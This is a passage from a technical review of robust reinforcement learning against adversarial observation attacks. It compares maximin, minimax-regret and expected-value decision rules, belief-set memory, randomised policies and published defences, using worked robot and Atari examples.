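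Whether the belief set is a good enough summary depends on what the agent is trying to guarantee. The maximin rule is also a simplification, because it uses a Q-value for each state in the set instead of a value for the set as a whole.

### When the set is enough

In *Sufficiently informative functions and the minimax feedback control of uncertain dynamic systems*, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1973) asked what a controller must remember when disturbances lie in known sets but have no known probabilities. They called an adequate summary of the past a "sufficiently informative function", by analogy with a sufficient statistic. Under some conditions, the best controller splits into an estimator, which updates the summary, and an actuator, which uses it to choose an action. In *Robust Control of Set-Valued Discrete-Time Dynamical Systems*, Baras and Patel (1998) obtained a similar split for nonlinear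 systems with persistent bounded noise.

The set of possible states is an adequate summary if the only cost comes at the end of the task, as Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2022) prove in *Approximate Information States for Worst-case Control of Uncertain Systems*. The set determines the worst final cost of each last action. It also determines which sets could follow each earlier action, so the agent can plan backwards from the end without any other record of the past. In terms of rewards, the value of a set M before the last step is

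V(M) = max over a of min over M′ of V(M′),

where M′ runs over the belief sets that could follow M after action a. At the last step, V(M) is the best worst-case reward over the states in M, which is what the maximin rule computes. Before that the two can differ, because V assigns a value to a whole set and Q assigns one to a single state.

The same construction appears in computer science research on games. *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2007) studies games on graphs where one player can't tell certain states apart. This player's "knowledge" is the set of states the game could be in, and it is updated in the same way as the belief set. Chatterjee and colleagues build a second game whose positions are these sets, so that nothing is hidden. The player has a fixed strategy that is certain to win the original game exactly when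 it has one in the second game. John Reif published a similar construction in 1984 for safety goals, such as never entering a forbidden state. Chatterjee and colleagues extend it to any goal that the player can check from its own observations and actions.

Observation attacks fit this framework because the theorem still holds if observations overlap and the opponent picks which one the player receives. But the opponent also picks every transition, so in a random environment a winning strategy must work for every possible outcome of the random transitions.

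In the game of sets, ruling out a state never makes winning harder. A strategy that is certain to win when the agent could be in any of five cells also wins when only two of them are possible. Chatterjee and colleagues use this fact to save memory by storing only the largest winning sets.

The number of sets can still grow exponentially with the number of states. The five-by-five grid has more than 33 million subsets of cells, but every belief lies inside a neighbourhood of at most five cells, so at most 25 × 31 = 775 sets can occur. Planning over sets would be easy on this grid, but not for images.

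### The maximin rule gives no credit for finding out

Suppose a robot is in one of two parallel corridors that are 0.8 metres apart, and the attacker can shift the robot's position reading by up to 0.5 metres. A reading halfway between the corridors fits both. The robot has to turn left in the left corridor and right in the right one. The correct turn ends the episode with a reward of 10, and the wrong turn ends it with −10.

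The robot can also wait, for a penalty of 0.5, or drive on, for a penalty of 1. Further along, the corridors are 1.5 metres apart, so no reading is consistent with both. The robot can make the same turns there. Ordinary Q-learning with γ = 0.9 gives these values at the starting point.

| Action | In the left corridor | In the right corridor | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 10 | −10 | −10 |
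| Turn right | −10 | 10 | −10 |
| Wait | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Drive on | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Under the maximin rule, the robot waits. Ordinary Q-values are calculated as if the agent will know the true state from the next step onwards, so waiting appears to lead to the same reward with a smaller penalty. But the attacker repeats the halfway reading, so the robot waits forever and its return is −0.5/(1 − 0.9) = −5. Driving on would have earned 8. A calculation over sets leads to the right choice, because waiting leads back to the same two-corridor set while driving on leads to a set with one corridor.

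QMDP, a well-known shortcut for POMDPs, has the same flaw. It averages ordinary Q-values over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities, which assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after one step. Control engineers use the term "dual control" for choosing actions that both steer a system and reveal information about it. *Minimax dual control with finite-dimensional information state* (Kjellqvist, 2023) gives an example where the controller can measure an object's distance from zero but not which side it is on. A simple controller can handle this by fixing the strength of its response in advance, then learning the direction as it acts and relearning it when necessary.

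Training under attack can solve the corridor problem. In the tabular algorithm of Sun and Zheng, the simulated attacker also hides the corridor at the next step, so the value of waiting falls to −0.5 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.7 and the robot drives on. Theorem 1 doesn't capture this argument for pessimistic training. However, the training works here because a single reading at the new location reveals the corridor. The algorithm ignores the value of information that the agent gains by combining readings with its memory, because the simulated agent keeps no history.

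This weakness may help explain why so many maximin agents never finished on the five-by-five grid. Suppose moves there fail only when a wall blocks them. Four moves left and four moves up then take the agent to the top-left corner from any cell, whatever the attacker reports. From there it can reach the gold in at most eight moves by counting its steps. If it avoids the bomb on the way to the corner, its return is at least 10 − 15 = −5. By comparison, the full method averaged −744 in its worst condition.

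The corner route works with any attack budget, because the agent doesn't need its readings. This counts against Venkatesh and colleagues' suspicion that the budget is too large for such a small map. The agent does need to know roughly where it started, to choose a corner and an order of moves that avoid the bomb. A rule that values each cell separately gives the agent no reason to head for a wall just to find out where it is.

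### Past losses can change the best action

In Sun and Zheng's setting, the agent sees its rewards only during training. Once deployed, it may not know how much it has already lost, and this can affect what it should do next.

Suppose a robot can't tell state 1 from state 2. If it is in state 1, it has lost nothing so far. If it is in state 2, it must have scraped a wall on the way and lost 10.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Worst case |
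|---|---|---|---|
| Reward so far | 0 | −10 | |
| Future reward from action a | −5 | −1 | −5 |
| Future reward from action b | −1 | −4 | −4 |
| Total with action a | −5 | −11 | −11 |
| Total with action b | −1 | −14 | −14 |

The maximin rule counts only future rewards, so it picks b. But a guarantees a better total for the whole episode, −11 instead of −14. The total is lowest in state 2 whichever action the robot takes, so the robot should pick the action that gives the higher total there.

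With a worst-case objective, past losses matter because they determine which state is the worst. An agent that maximizes its average return can ignore them, because they lower the average for every action by the same amount. Letting these unrecoverable losses influence that agent's decision would be the sunk-cost fallacy. If the robot's owner only cares about what happens from now on, b is the right choice instead, and the belief set is enough.

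Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2022), in *On Robust Control of Partially Observed Uncertain Systems with Additive Costs*, show what the agent must remember to guarantee a total. It needs one extra number for each possible state, the worst past total with which it could have arrived there. In terms of rewards without discounting, call this number W(s). After action a, the agent updates it by

W′(s′) = min over s of [W(s) + R(s,a)],

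where s runs over the states in the old belief that could have led to s′. The agent then drops every s′ that the new reading rules out. It only needs the worst total for each state because two histories that end in the same state have the same possible futures, so the one with the lower total always stays behind.

An alternative is to store every possible pair of state and past total, but this takes far more memory. With five states and ten possible totals, there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, sets of pairs. Keeping only the worst total for each state reduces the number to about 10⁵.

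The agent doesn't need the extra numbers if every loss before the last step depends only on its action, because it then knows its own total. The five-by-five grid meets this condition if the gold and the bomb both end the episode, since every other step adds a loss of 1 wherever the agent is. CartPole does too, because the agent earns one point per step until the pole falls. Ignoring past losses therefore can't explain the poor results on the grid. It would matter more for a robot whose losses from energy use or damage depend on where it is.

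*Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) extends this theory to tasks scored by their worst single moment, and applies it to a reinforcement learning problem.

### How rough can the set be?

Learned beliefs such as BP-DQN's 30 candidates only approximate the set of possible states. In their 2022 work on final costs, Dave and colleagues bound how much this error can change the worst case. They measure the error by the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other. If a value changes by at most L per unit of distance, replacing one set with another changes the worst-case value by at most L times the Hausdorff distance between them.

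For example, suppose the true belief covers 0.8 metres of a corridor and the agent checks five evenly spaced candidate positions, including both ends. Every possible position is then within 0.1 metres of a candidate. With L = 4 per metre, the agent's worst-case value is wrong by at most 0.4. If all five candidates lie in the left half, the Hausdorff distance is at least 0.4 metres and the error can reach 1.6 or more. A learned belief therefore needs a candidate near every possible state, including unlikely ones, and being accurate on average doesn't guarantee this.

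In their work on total costs, Dave and colleagues tested rough sets on a pursuit problem. An agent on a nine-by-nine grid chased a target whose position it could observe only to within one cell. The agent's cost was its distance from the target after six steps, plus 0.5 for each diagonal move. Across six starting positions, exact planning took 48 to 1,343 seconds, and planning with a coarser grid of target positions took 14 to 471 seconds.

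The coarser planner calculated the same worst-case cost as the exact planner in three cases and a higher one in two. In the remaining case, it calculated a worst-case cost of 8.5, although no strategy can guarantee less than 9.5. Approximate sets can thus lead an agent to underestimate its worst-case cost, even when it plans correctly over them.

### A coin toss can beat every fixed action

Suppose the agent can't tell two states apart and has two actions. The first earns 1 in one state and 0 in the other, and the second does the reverse. Either action could earn 0, so the maximin rule ranks them equally. If the agent instead takes the first action with probability p, it earns p on average in one state and 1 − p in the other. The smaller of these is the average it can guarantee, and this is highest when the agent chooses by coin toss, which guarantees 0.5.

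A randomised version of the rule picks probabilities p(a) for the actions that achieve

max over p of min over s in M of Σₐ p(a)Q(s,a).

This is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly if there are few actions and candidate states. Sun and Zheng use definite actions because their method builds on Q-learning.

Randomising helps when different actions fail in different states. In the past-losses example, if only future rewards count, taking a with probability 3/7 and b otherwise guarantees an average of −19/7 ≈ −2.71, while always taking b guarantees only −4. If the earlier loss of 10 also counts, no mixture beats always taking a. Randomising doesn't help the doorway robot either, because stopping is safe at every position it might be in.

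The five-by-five grid has a more serious example. Suppose the agent is next to the bomb with no useful history, and the attacker reports the bomb's cell as the agent's position. The agent could be on any of the bomb's four sides, and each of the four moves would take it into the bomb from one of them. A policy that always makes the same move at this reading will therefore always hit the bomb from one side. A policy that picks a move uniformly at random will hit it a quarter of the time from every side.

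Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that randomizing actions can improve a whole policy. In their three-state example, every memoryless policy that fixes one action per observation does worse than a coin toss when starting from at least one of the states.

Chatterjee and colleagues give an example where the player must randomise to be almost certain of winning. The opponent repeatedly moves the game into one of two states that look the same, and the player has to guess which. A correct guess lets the player reach the target, and a wrong one leads to another round. If the player uses a fixed strategy, an opponent who knows it can make every guess wrong. If the player guesses by tossing a coin, the chance of not having won after ten rounds is 1/1,024, and it halves with each further round.

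In such games, a player can win with probability 1 without being certain to win, because an endless run of wrong guesses remains possible. The result that the set of possible states is enough applies only when the player must be certain to win. Chatterjee and colleagues need a different and much more complicated construction for randomised strategies.

The coin toss protects the agent only if the attacker must choose the reading before the toss and can't predict the result. An attacker who knows the state of the agent's random number generator faces a fixed policy again. The guarantee also holds only on average, so an agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to turn can still hit the wall.

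### No policy is best from every start

Zhang and colleagues also used the three-state example to prove that there may be no memoryless policy, even a randomised one, that is best from every starting state. They left the question open for policies with memory, and Kaplowitz and colleagues answered it in September 2026 using the same example.

In that example, moving on earns a reward only in the first state, staying earns one only in the other two, and the attacker can report any state. With γ = 0.99, always staying has a worst-case value of 0 from the first state and 100 from each of the others, compared with 50 from every state for tossing a coin. A policy that is best from every start must therefore earn at least 50 from the first state and 100 from the third. The proof shows that no policy can do both:

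1. Suppose the agent starts in the first state and the attacker always reports the truth. To earn anything, the agent must at some point have a positive probability of moving on. Until then, it stays at every step and sees nothing but reports of the first state.
2. Now suppose the agent starts in the third state and the attacker also reports the first state at every step. The agent sees exactly the same history, so it stays until the same point and then may move on.
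3. In the third state, moving on earns 0 instead of 1. The agent's value is therefore below 100.

Memory can make this loss small but can't remove it. If the agent first considers moving on after ten steps, for example, it loses at least 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 by doing so. Moving on later or less often reduces this loss if the agent started in the third state, but it also reduces what the agent earns if it started in the first.

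As with the doorway robot, the conflict disappears once the agent knows how likely each starting state is. Always staying averages 80 if the agent starts in the first state 20% of the time. If it starts there 80% of the time, always staying averages only 20, and tossing a coin is better. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that, for any given starting probabilities, a policy with the best worst-case average exists if both sides can remember everything and randomise.

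They also prove that such a policy forms an equilibrium with some attack, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, so the agent loses nothing by committing first. In the two-state guessing example, an attacker gains nothing from knowing that the agent will toss a fair coin.

In 2023, He and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists under certain conditions in games with several agents, where each agent faces its own attacker. According to *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL using Curriculum Learning* (2023), they converted the problem into a two-player game with a finite number of strategies, where neither player forgets anything. In *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022), Han, Su and colleagues proved that games with several agents may also have no policy that is best from every state. They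 suggest maximizing the worst-case expected value instead, and prove that some policy does this.

### What an optimal defender remembers

Kaplowitz and colleagues' algorithm gives a more complete answer to what the agent must remember. It turns the problem into a game where only the attacker sees the true state. Each time step is split in two, and in each half one player acts while the other has only a dummy move. Each half-step is discounted by √γ, so a full step is still discounted by γ, and the algorithm rescales the rewards to keep every return the same.

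The solver keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of the game. It explores the branches where the gap between the bounds matters most, and stops when the gap at the start is small enough. The lower bound comes with a strategy for the agent, which carries two things from one step to the next:

- **The set of possible states,** which depends only on the previous set, the action and the new observation, just like the belief set.
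- **A guaranteed future value for each state in that set.**

In the two-state guessing example, always taking the first action guarantees an average of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, written (1, 0). Always taking the other action guarantees (0, 1), and choosing by coin toss guarantees (0.5, 0.5). The belief set is the same in all three cases, so it doesn't record which guarantee the agent should aim for. That can depend on the agent's history, because at an earlier step it may have accepted less in one state in return for more in the other.

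The strategy doesn't need a probability for each state, so the agent can use it against an unknown attacker, whose policy would determine those probabilities. The agent follows the plan attached to its current list of guarantees and replaces the list after each action and observation.

An example from the same paper shows how much memory can matter to the attacker. The agent first chooses A or B. A leads to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability, and B leads to state 1 or state 2. The agent then receives a possibly false reading and makes a final choice. It can bet that it is in state 2, which earns 2 if right and −2 if wrong, or choose a safer action, which earns 0 at best.

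The attacker can report state 1 as 1 or 2, state 2 as 2 or 3, and state 3 as 3 or 1. An attacker with memory reports 3 every time after A and 2 every time after B, so the readings are useless and the agent can earn at most 0 on average. The agent can guarantee 0 by ignoring the readings and betting on state 2. A memoryless attacker must report state 2 the same way after A and after B, so it can't hide state 2 completely in both cases. Under this attacker's best rule, the agent earns 0.25 on average.

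The 0.25 figure assumes that the attacker commits to its memoryless rule before the agent responds, so an agent that has to commit first isn't guaranteed that value. The comparison shows that memory helps the attacker in this game, but not that the agent is worse off having memory too.

Memory helped the agent in the Atari game Freeway. Kaplowitz and colleagues looked 12 decisions ahead, with each decision lasting 30 frames. With the standard start, the agent could play perfectly by following a fixed sequence of moves without looking at the screen, so observation attacks were harmless. The researchers therefore started the game from one of two similar-looking positions with equal probability and let the attacker make either one look like the other.

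| Players in Freeway | Agent's value |
|---|---|
| No attacker | 0.857 |
| Agent and attacker both use history | 0.817 |
| Agent and attacker are both memoryless | 0.759 |

When both the agent and the attacker can use their history, the attack causes about 59% less loss than when neither has memory. The test is narrow, with only two starting positions and a short horizon, and the memoryless value is an approximation. But the result shows that an agent can sometimes gain more from memory than its attacker does.

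The algorithm's solving time grows quickly as the game gets longer. The next table gives the average over five random games of each length.

| Time steps | States | Solving time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 743 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 12,263 | 1.48 |
| 8 | 196,583 | 52.49 |

Solving a game with ten steps and 3.1 million states took 2,200 seconds on one processor core and 8.6 gigabytes of memory. If every two extra steps multiply the time by 30, a game with 20 steps would take about 1,700 years. Freeway took only 2.07 seconds because many of its histories lead to equivalent situations, which the researchers merged before solving the game.

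Some versions of the problem have no general solution. *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* (2011) notes that no algorithm can always decide whether a player with partial observations can reach a target with probability at least one half, even when there is no opponent. Kaplowitz and colleagues avoid this by discounting future rewards and accepting an approximate answer. For longer games, they suggest looking only a limited number of steps ahead or using neural networks to estimate values, but the agent would then lose the guarantee.

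## When is the worst case the wrong thing to optimise?

The maximin rule does not account for how likely each state in the belief set is. If the doorway robot might be beside the wall, it makes the same choice whether the chance is 50% or one in a billion. An agent can therefore give up a lot of ordinary reward to avoid a loss that almost never happens.

The attacker controls only the readings, so probabilities still matter, despite the usual reply that an informed attacker can bring about the bad case whenever it likes. Suppose the robot drives to 3.2 metres, where turning earns 8 and stopping earns 2, but 1% of the time its wheels slip and leave it at 2.7, where turning earns −10. The attacker can't make slips more common, so a robot that turns whatever it reads averages 0.99 × 8 − 0.01 × 10 = 7.82 against any attacker. A maximin robot stops at a reading of 3.2, which the attacker can always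 show it, so it can be sure of only 2.

The game objective favours turning here because it takes the worst case over attacks but averages over chance events in the environment. The maximin rule takes the worst case over both, so some of its caution comes from chance events rather than the attacker.

Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, call maximin objectives "extremely conservative". In their tests with no attacker, CARRL scored 13 in Pong and 849 in the Atari game BankHeist, while an ordinary agent scored 21 and 1,350. Attacks barely changed CARRL's mediocre BankHeist score. On a simulated motorway, CARRL scored 24.4 without an attack, about as much as an ordinary DQN, but only 4.9 against a learned attacker. That attacker's budget was about 20% larger than the one used in training, so CARRL's one-step guarantee may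 not have applied.

### Three rules, three actions

Suppose the robot has narrowed its position to either 2.7 or 3.2 metres, and it can now also turn slowly. Turning slowly does little damage if the robot hits the wall, but earns slightly less reward in the doorway.

The regret of an action in a given state is the value of the best action there minus the value of the action taken:

regret(s,a) = max over a′ of Q(s,a′) − Q(s,a).

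The minimax regret rule picks the action with the smallest maximum regret over the belief set. The last column of the table assumes a 10% chance that the robot is beside the wall.

| Action | At 2.7 m (wall) | At 3.2 m (doorway) | Worst case | Largest regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | −10 | 8 | −10 | 12 | 6.2 |
| Turn slowly | −1 | 6 | −1 | 3 | 5.3 |
| Stop | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

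The robot stops under maximin, turns slowly under minimax regret, and turns at full speed under expected value. Stopping has a regret of 6 because the robot misses the 8 it could have earned in the doorway. Maximin does not count missed opportunities unless they lower the worst case.

The action with the highest expected value depends on the probability of being beside the wall. Turning at full speed is best below about 18%, turning slowly is best from there up to about 57%, and stopping is best above that.

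Minimax regret needs no probabilities, but adding an option that the agent would never take can change which action this rule selects. If we add a reckless shortcut that earns 20 in the doorway and −200 beside the wall, none of the three rules would select it, but it raises the best possible reward in the doorway to 20. The largest regret is then 12 for a full-speed turn, 14 for a slow turn and 18 for stopping, so minimax regret switches to the full-speed turn, although the wall is no safer than before.

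### Reducing the damage an attack does

Belaire and colleagues define regret differently. They compare the same policy with and without an attacker:

regret = V^π(s̃) − V^{π,ω}(s̃).

The first term is the return if the observation is correct and nobody attacks, and the second is the return under attack ω. A robot that always drives into the wall has no regret by this definition, because an attacker can't make it do any worse. The objective must therefore also reward a high return when nobody is attacking.

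Minimising this regret directly is impractical. There can be infinitely many attacks to check, and Q-learning doesn't apply because the best plan for the rest of an episode may not be part of the best plan for the whole. The researchers instead minimise an approximation called cumulative contradictory expected regret, written C here:

C(s̃) = R(s̃,a) − min over s̄ in B(s̃) of R(s̄,a) + γE[C(s̃′)], where a = π(s̃).

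At a reading of 3.2, turning adds 8 − (−10) = 18 to its total and stopping adds 0. One version of the defence, RAD-DRN, learns these totals much as a DQN learns returns, then picks the action with the lowest total. To make it less cautious, the researchers train another network to choose at each step between the action with the highest value and the one with the lowest regret, with the aim of maximising V − βC.

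In a one-step task, V − βC equals (1 − β) times the reward at the observed state plus β times the worst reward, so choosing β amounts to choosing a probability for the worst case. The doorway robot turns if β is below one third and stops if β is above one third.

C also depends only on immediate rewards. On the five-by-five grid, most steps give a reward of −1 whichever way the agent goes, so an attacker could send it the wrong way for a hundred steps without increasing C. This may be why RAD-DRN did poorly in Pong, where most steps give no reward. It scored 14 under both attacks, while RAD-PPO, a policy-gradient version, stayed above 20.

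Results on the motorway were better. The next table shows results for an attack made only at selected moments, with six to eight attempts against each agent. Without the attack, all the agents scored about 22. RAD-CHT trains against increasingly sophisticated attackers.

| Defence | Attempts that changed the action | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| RADIAL | 5% | 4.2 |
| WocaR | 12% | 6.6 |
| RAD-DRN | 40% | 9.9 |
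| RAD-PPO | 10% | 18.0 |
| RAD-CHT | 60% | 20.1 |

RADIAL's agent rarely changed its action but performed very badly when it did. RAD-CHT's agent changed its action most often but lost the least, because it kept to situations where a wrong action did little harm.

Andam and colleagues limit the same gap instead of minimising it. Their agent maximises its ordinary return J, as long as an attack would reduce the return by no more than a fraction η of the current policy's J. With η = 0.1 and a current return of 100, a policy that earns 95 normally and 87 under attack is acceptable, but one that earns 100 and 80 isn't. The agent can't measure its worst-case return exactly, so the method limits an upper bound on the gap. If that bound is loose, the agent is more cautious than η requires.

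### Guessing probabilities without knowing the attacker

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, replace the worst case with an average over possible true states. They define adversarial counterfactual error as

V(s̃) − U(b),

where V(s̃) is the agent's return if the observation is true and nobody attacks, b gives a probability to each possible true state, and U(b) is the expected return under attack. In training, the agent maximises its ordinary return minus λ times an approximation of this error. The approximation adds up differences in reward, like C above, but uses the average reward under b instead of the lowest reward in the ball.

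Calculating b by Bayes' rule would require knowing how the attacker chooses observations. The researchers instead assume that it prefers those that change the agent's behaviour most. Their simpler formula, A2B, gives each candidate state s̄ a probability proportional to

exp(D(π(s̄) ‖ π(s̃))),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's action probabilities in the two states. Suppose a robot that can only turn or stop turns 90% of the time at a reading of 3.2 and 10% of the time at 2.7. The divergence is 0.8 × ln 9 ≈ 1.76, so when the robot reads 3.2, A2B makes being beside the wall e^1.76 ≈ 5.8 times as likely as being in the doorway. The probabilities are 85% and 15%.

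A second formula, A3B, also considers whether the attacker had a better option. It simulates 50 steps of PGD from each candidate state to find the most disruptive observation, ν(s̄), then calculates a score:

z(s̄) = D(π(s̃) ‖ π(s̄)) / D(π(ν(s̄)) ‖ π(s̄)).

Each candidate's probability is proportional to e^z, where z is its score. The score is close to 0 if an attacker there could have shown something far more disruptive. If PGD finds the strongest option, z lies between 0 and 1, so no candidate can be more than e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as another. With two candidates, each probability must lie between 27% and 73%, so A3B can never come close to ruling either out. In the doorway example, A3B gives a 73% chance of being beside the wall. With that probability at 73% or 85%, a robot choosing by expected value from the three-action table would stop, as maximin does.

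Both formulas give the observed state the lowest possible weight, because its divergence from itself is zero. The researchers criticise game-theoretic defences for assuming that an attacker is always present, but their own beliefs also favour the possibility that the observation has been altered. The ordinary-return term has to offset this, and λ determines by how much.

The assumption about the attacker can also fail, because a large change in behaviour may be harmless while a small one can cause a crash. An attacker who knows the formula could choose a damaging observation that gives the true state little weight. Belaire and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on the divergence being a good measure of an attack's strength.

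On Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, A3B averaged 3,766 without an attack and 3,370 under the maximal action difference attack, which tends to choose the observations A3B expects. Under PA-AD, an attack that plans ahead, it averaged 2,580, still above RAD's 2,403. Protected, a defence that switches between policies over hundreds of episodes, beat A3B under PA-AD on three of four robots. The researchers consider such adaptation unsuitable for self-driving, because a car can't be allowed to crash repeatedly while it learns.

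Some of the comparisons are questionable because the older defences may not have faced the same attacks as A2B and A3B. On the motorway, the scores of several older defences match those in the regret paper by Belaire and colleagues to the last digit, although the two papers describe the attacks differently.

### When robustness costs nothing

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that agents often don't have to give up ordinary reward to be robust. Its consistency assumption is that every state in the ε-ball around the true state has the same best action. An agent with accurate Q-values then acts correctly whichever of these states the attacker reports, so the ordinary optimal policy is also the best policy under attack, from every starting state.

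Taken literally, this assumption rules out most tasks with continuous states. If the robot moves along the corridor in steps smaller than ε, the best action can't change from one step to the next. It must therefore be the same everywhere, so the robot never has a reason to turn at the doorway.

Li and colleagues therefore argue that exceptions are rare. They prove that exceptions lie within about ε of states where two actions tie or the Q-function jumps, and estimate their total volume as roughly εᵈ for a state with d coordinates. That estimate holds if the ties are isolated points, but when two regions with different best actions meet along a boundary, the volume near it shrinks only in proportion to ε. On a ten-by-ten map with ε = 0.5, exceptions could occur in a strip around a single straight boundary from side to side, which covers 10% of the map. An agent may also have to cross that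 strip in every episode.

The assumption is much more plausible for small changes to images. In Sun and colleagues' driving scenes, pixel noise doesn't change whether the car should brake, but SHIFT does. Li and colleagues (2025) build the assumption into their attack model and call the difference from the general problem negligible. That is reasonable for faint pixel noise but not for the doorway robot.

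The theory also explains why an ordinary DQN is fragile even when robustness should be free. Ordinary training keeps the average error low, but there can still be a small region of bad Q-values near almost every state, and an attacker needs only one. The researchers' method, CAR-DQN, reduces the largest error in each ball instead:

loss = Σᵢ αᵢ max over s̃ in B(sᵢ) of |yᵢ − Q(s̃,aᵢ)|.

Here yᵢ is the ordinary Bellman target at the true state sᵢ, and the weight αᵢ is larger for examples with larger errors. In the doorway example, the value of turning at a reading of 3.2 would have to match both −10 and 8. The best compromise is −1, which is wrong by 9 in both cases.

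The next table shows average scores in RoadRunner, an Atari game, with and without PGD attacks. An ordinary DQN scored 41,492 without an attack and 0 under an attack with a budget of 1/255.

| Agent | Training budget | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAR-DQN | 1/255 | 49,398 | 49,456 | 28,588 | 15,592 |
| Radial-DQN | 1/255 | 46,224 | 45,990 | 42,162 | 23,248 |
| CAR-DQN | 5/255 | 42,545 | 43,230 | 37,845 | 39,235 |
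| Radial-DQN | 5/255 | 35,160 | 36,158 | 36,732 | 34,826 |

CAR-DQN's score did not drop under PGD attacks at the budget it was trained for, but it performed worse than Radial-DQN under larger ones. Training it for 5/255 instead of 1/255 cut its score without an attack by 14%. The larger budget may have lowered the score by making training more difficult, even if the best action was the same throughout the larger ball.

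### Limiting the attacker during training

Strong attacks during training can make an agent too cautious or stop it from learning. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a narrow bridge. Attacks near the bridge can teach the agent to take another route if there is one. If the bridge is the only way to the goal, an attacker that hides all useful information there makes the task impossible, and the agent learns nothing about crossing safely.

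Their method limits how much reward the training attacker may destroy. For each state and action, an allowed attack must leave the agent able to earn at least

Q_worst + α(Q_clean − Q_worst),

where Q_clean is the best achievable value without an attack and Q_worst is the best achievable value under the strongest attack. If these are 100 and 20, and α is 0.6, the attack must leave at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68 within reach.

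α also determines how much ordinary reward the agent should give up for safety. If every attack does the maximum damage allowed, the agent should prefer a safer action when its gain in the worst case exceeds α/(1 − α) times its loss without an attack. Suppose a short route is worth 100 without an attack and 20 in the worst case, while a safer route is worth 90 and 40. The safer route gains 20 in the worst case and loses 10 without an attack. At α = 0.6, the gain must exceed 15, so the agent should take the safer route. At α = 0.7, the gain must exceed about 23.3, so the agent should take the short route.

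In deep reinforcement learning, the best achievable values are unknown. Schott and colleagues estimate them using a slowly updated copy of the agent and a network that predicts the agent's return at different attack strengths. At each step, the program checks 40 candidate attacks and finds the strongest one that preserves enough reward. It then picks a strength at random, usually below this limit but occasionally above it, so that the network is also trained on stronger attacks.

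In a small grid where the attacker changed the agent's movements, ordinary worst-case planning avoided the goal, but planning with α = 0.3 reached it. In tests of observation attacks on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, agents trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 did well across a wide range of attack strengths, and 0.6 worked best. The agent trained with 0.6 also beat agents trained with random attack strengths, whether or not they were under attack. Agents trained at one fixed strength were robust mainly to attacks of about that strength.

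The evidence comes from one robot and three training runs per setting, and the main test attack accounted only for the current step. The method also can't guarantee that a deployed agent keeps a fraction α of its reward, because a real attacker doesn't have to leave it any.

### Where maximin is still the better choice

Maximin makes most sense when an informed attacker can exploit the worst state at will and a failure there does great harm. In the three-action example, turning at full speed beats stopping if the chance of being beside the wall is below one third. If a full-speed crash means a loss of 1,000 instead of 10, that threshold falls to about 0.6%. The robot's owner would then need a very reliable estimate of the probability to justify turning, but the attacker can make inaccurate any estimate based on past readings.

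How often the attacker can exploit the worst state depends on the task as well as on ε. The attacker gets a chance on every trip if the robot's route to the doorway passes the wall, but has to wait for a rare slip if only a slip puts the robot there. On the continuous grid of Venkatesh and colleagues, maximin clearly beat the greedy rule against matched attackers. Even rare opportunities can justify caution when the loss is large enough. With a 1% chance of slipping and a reward of −1,000 for a crash, always turning averages 0.99 × 8 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −2.08, so the robot does better to stop and take a reward of 2.
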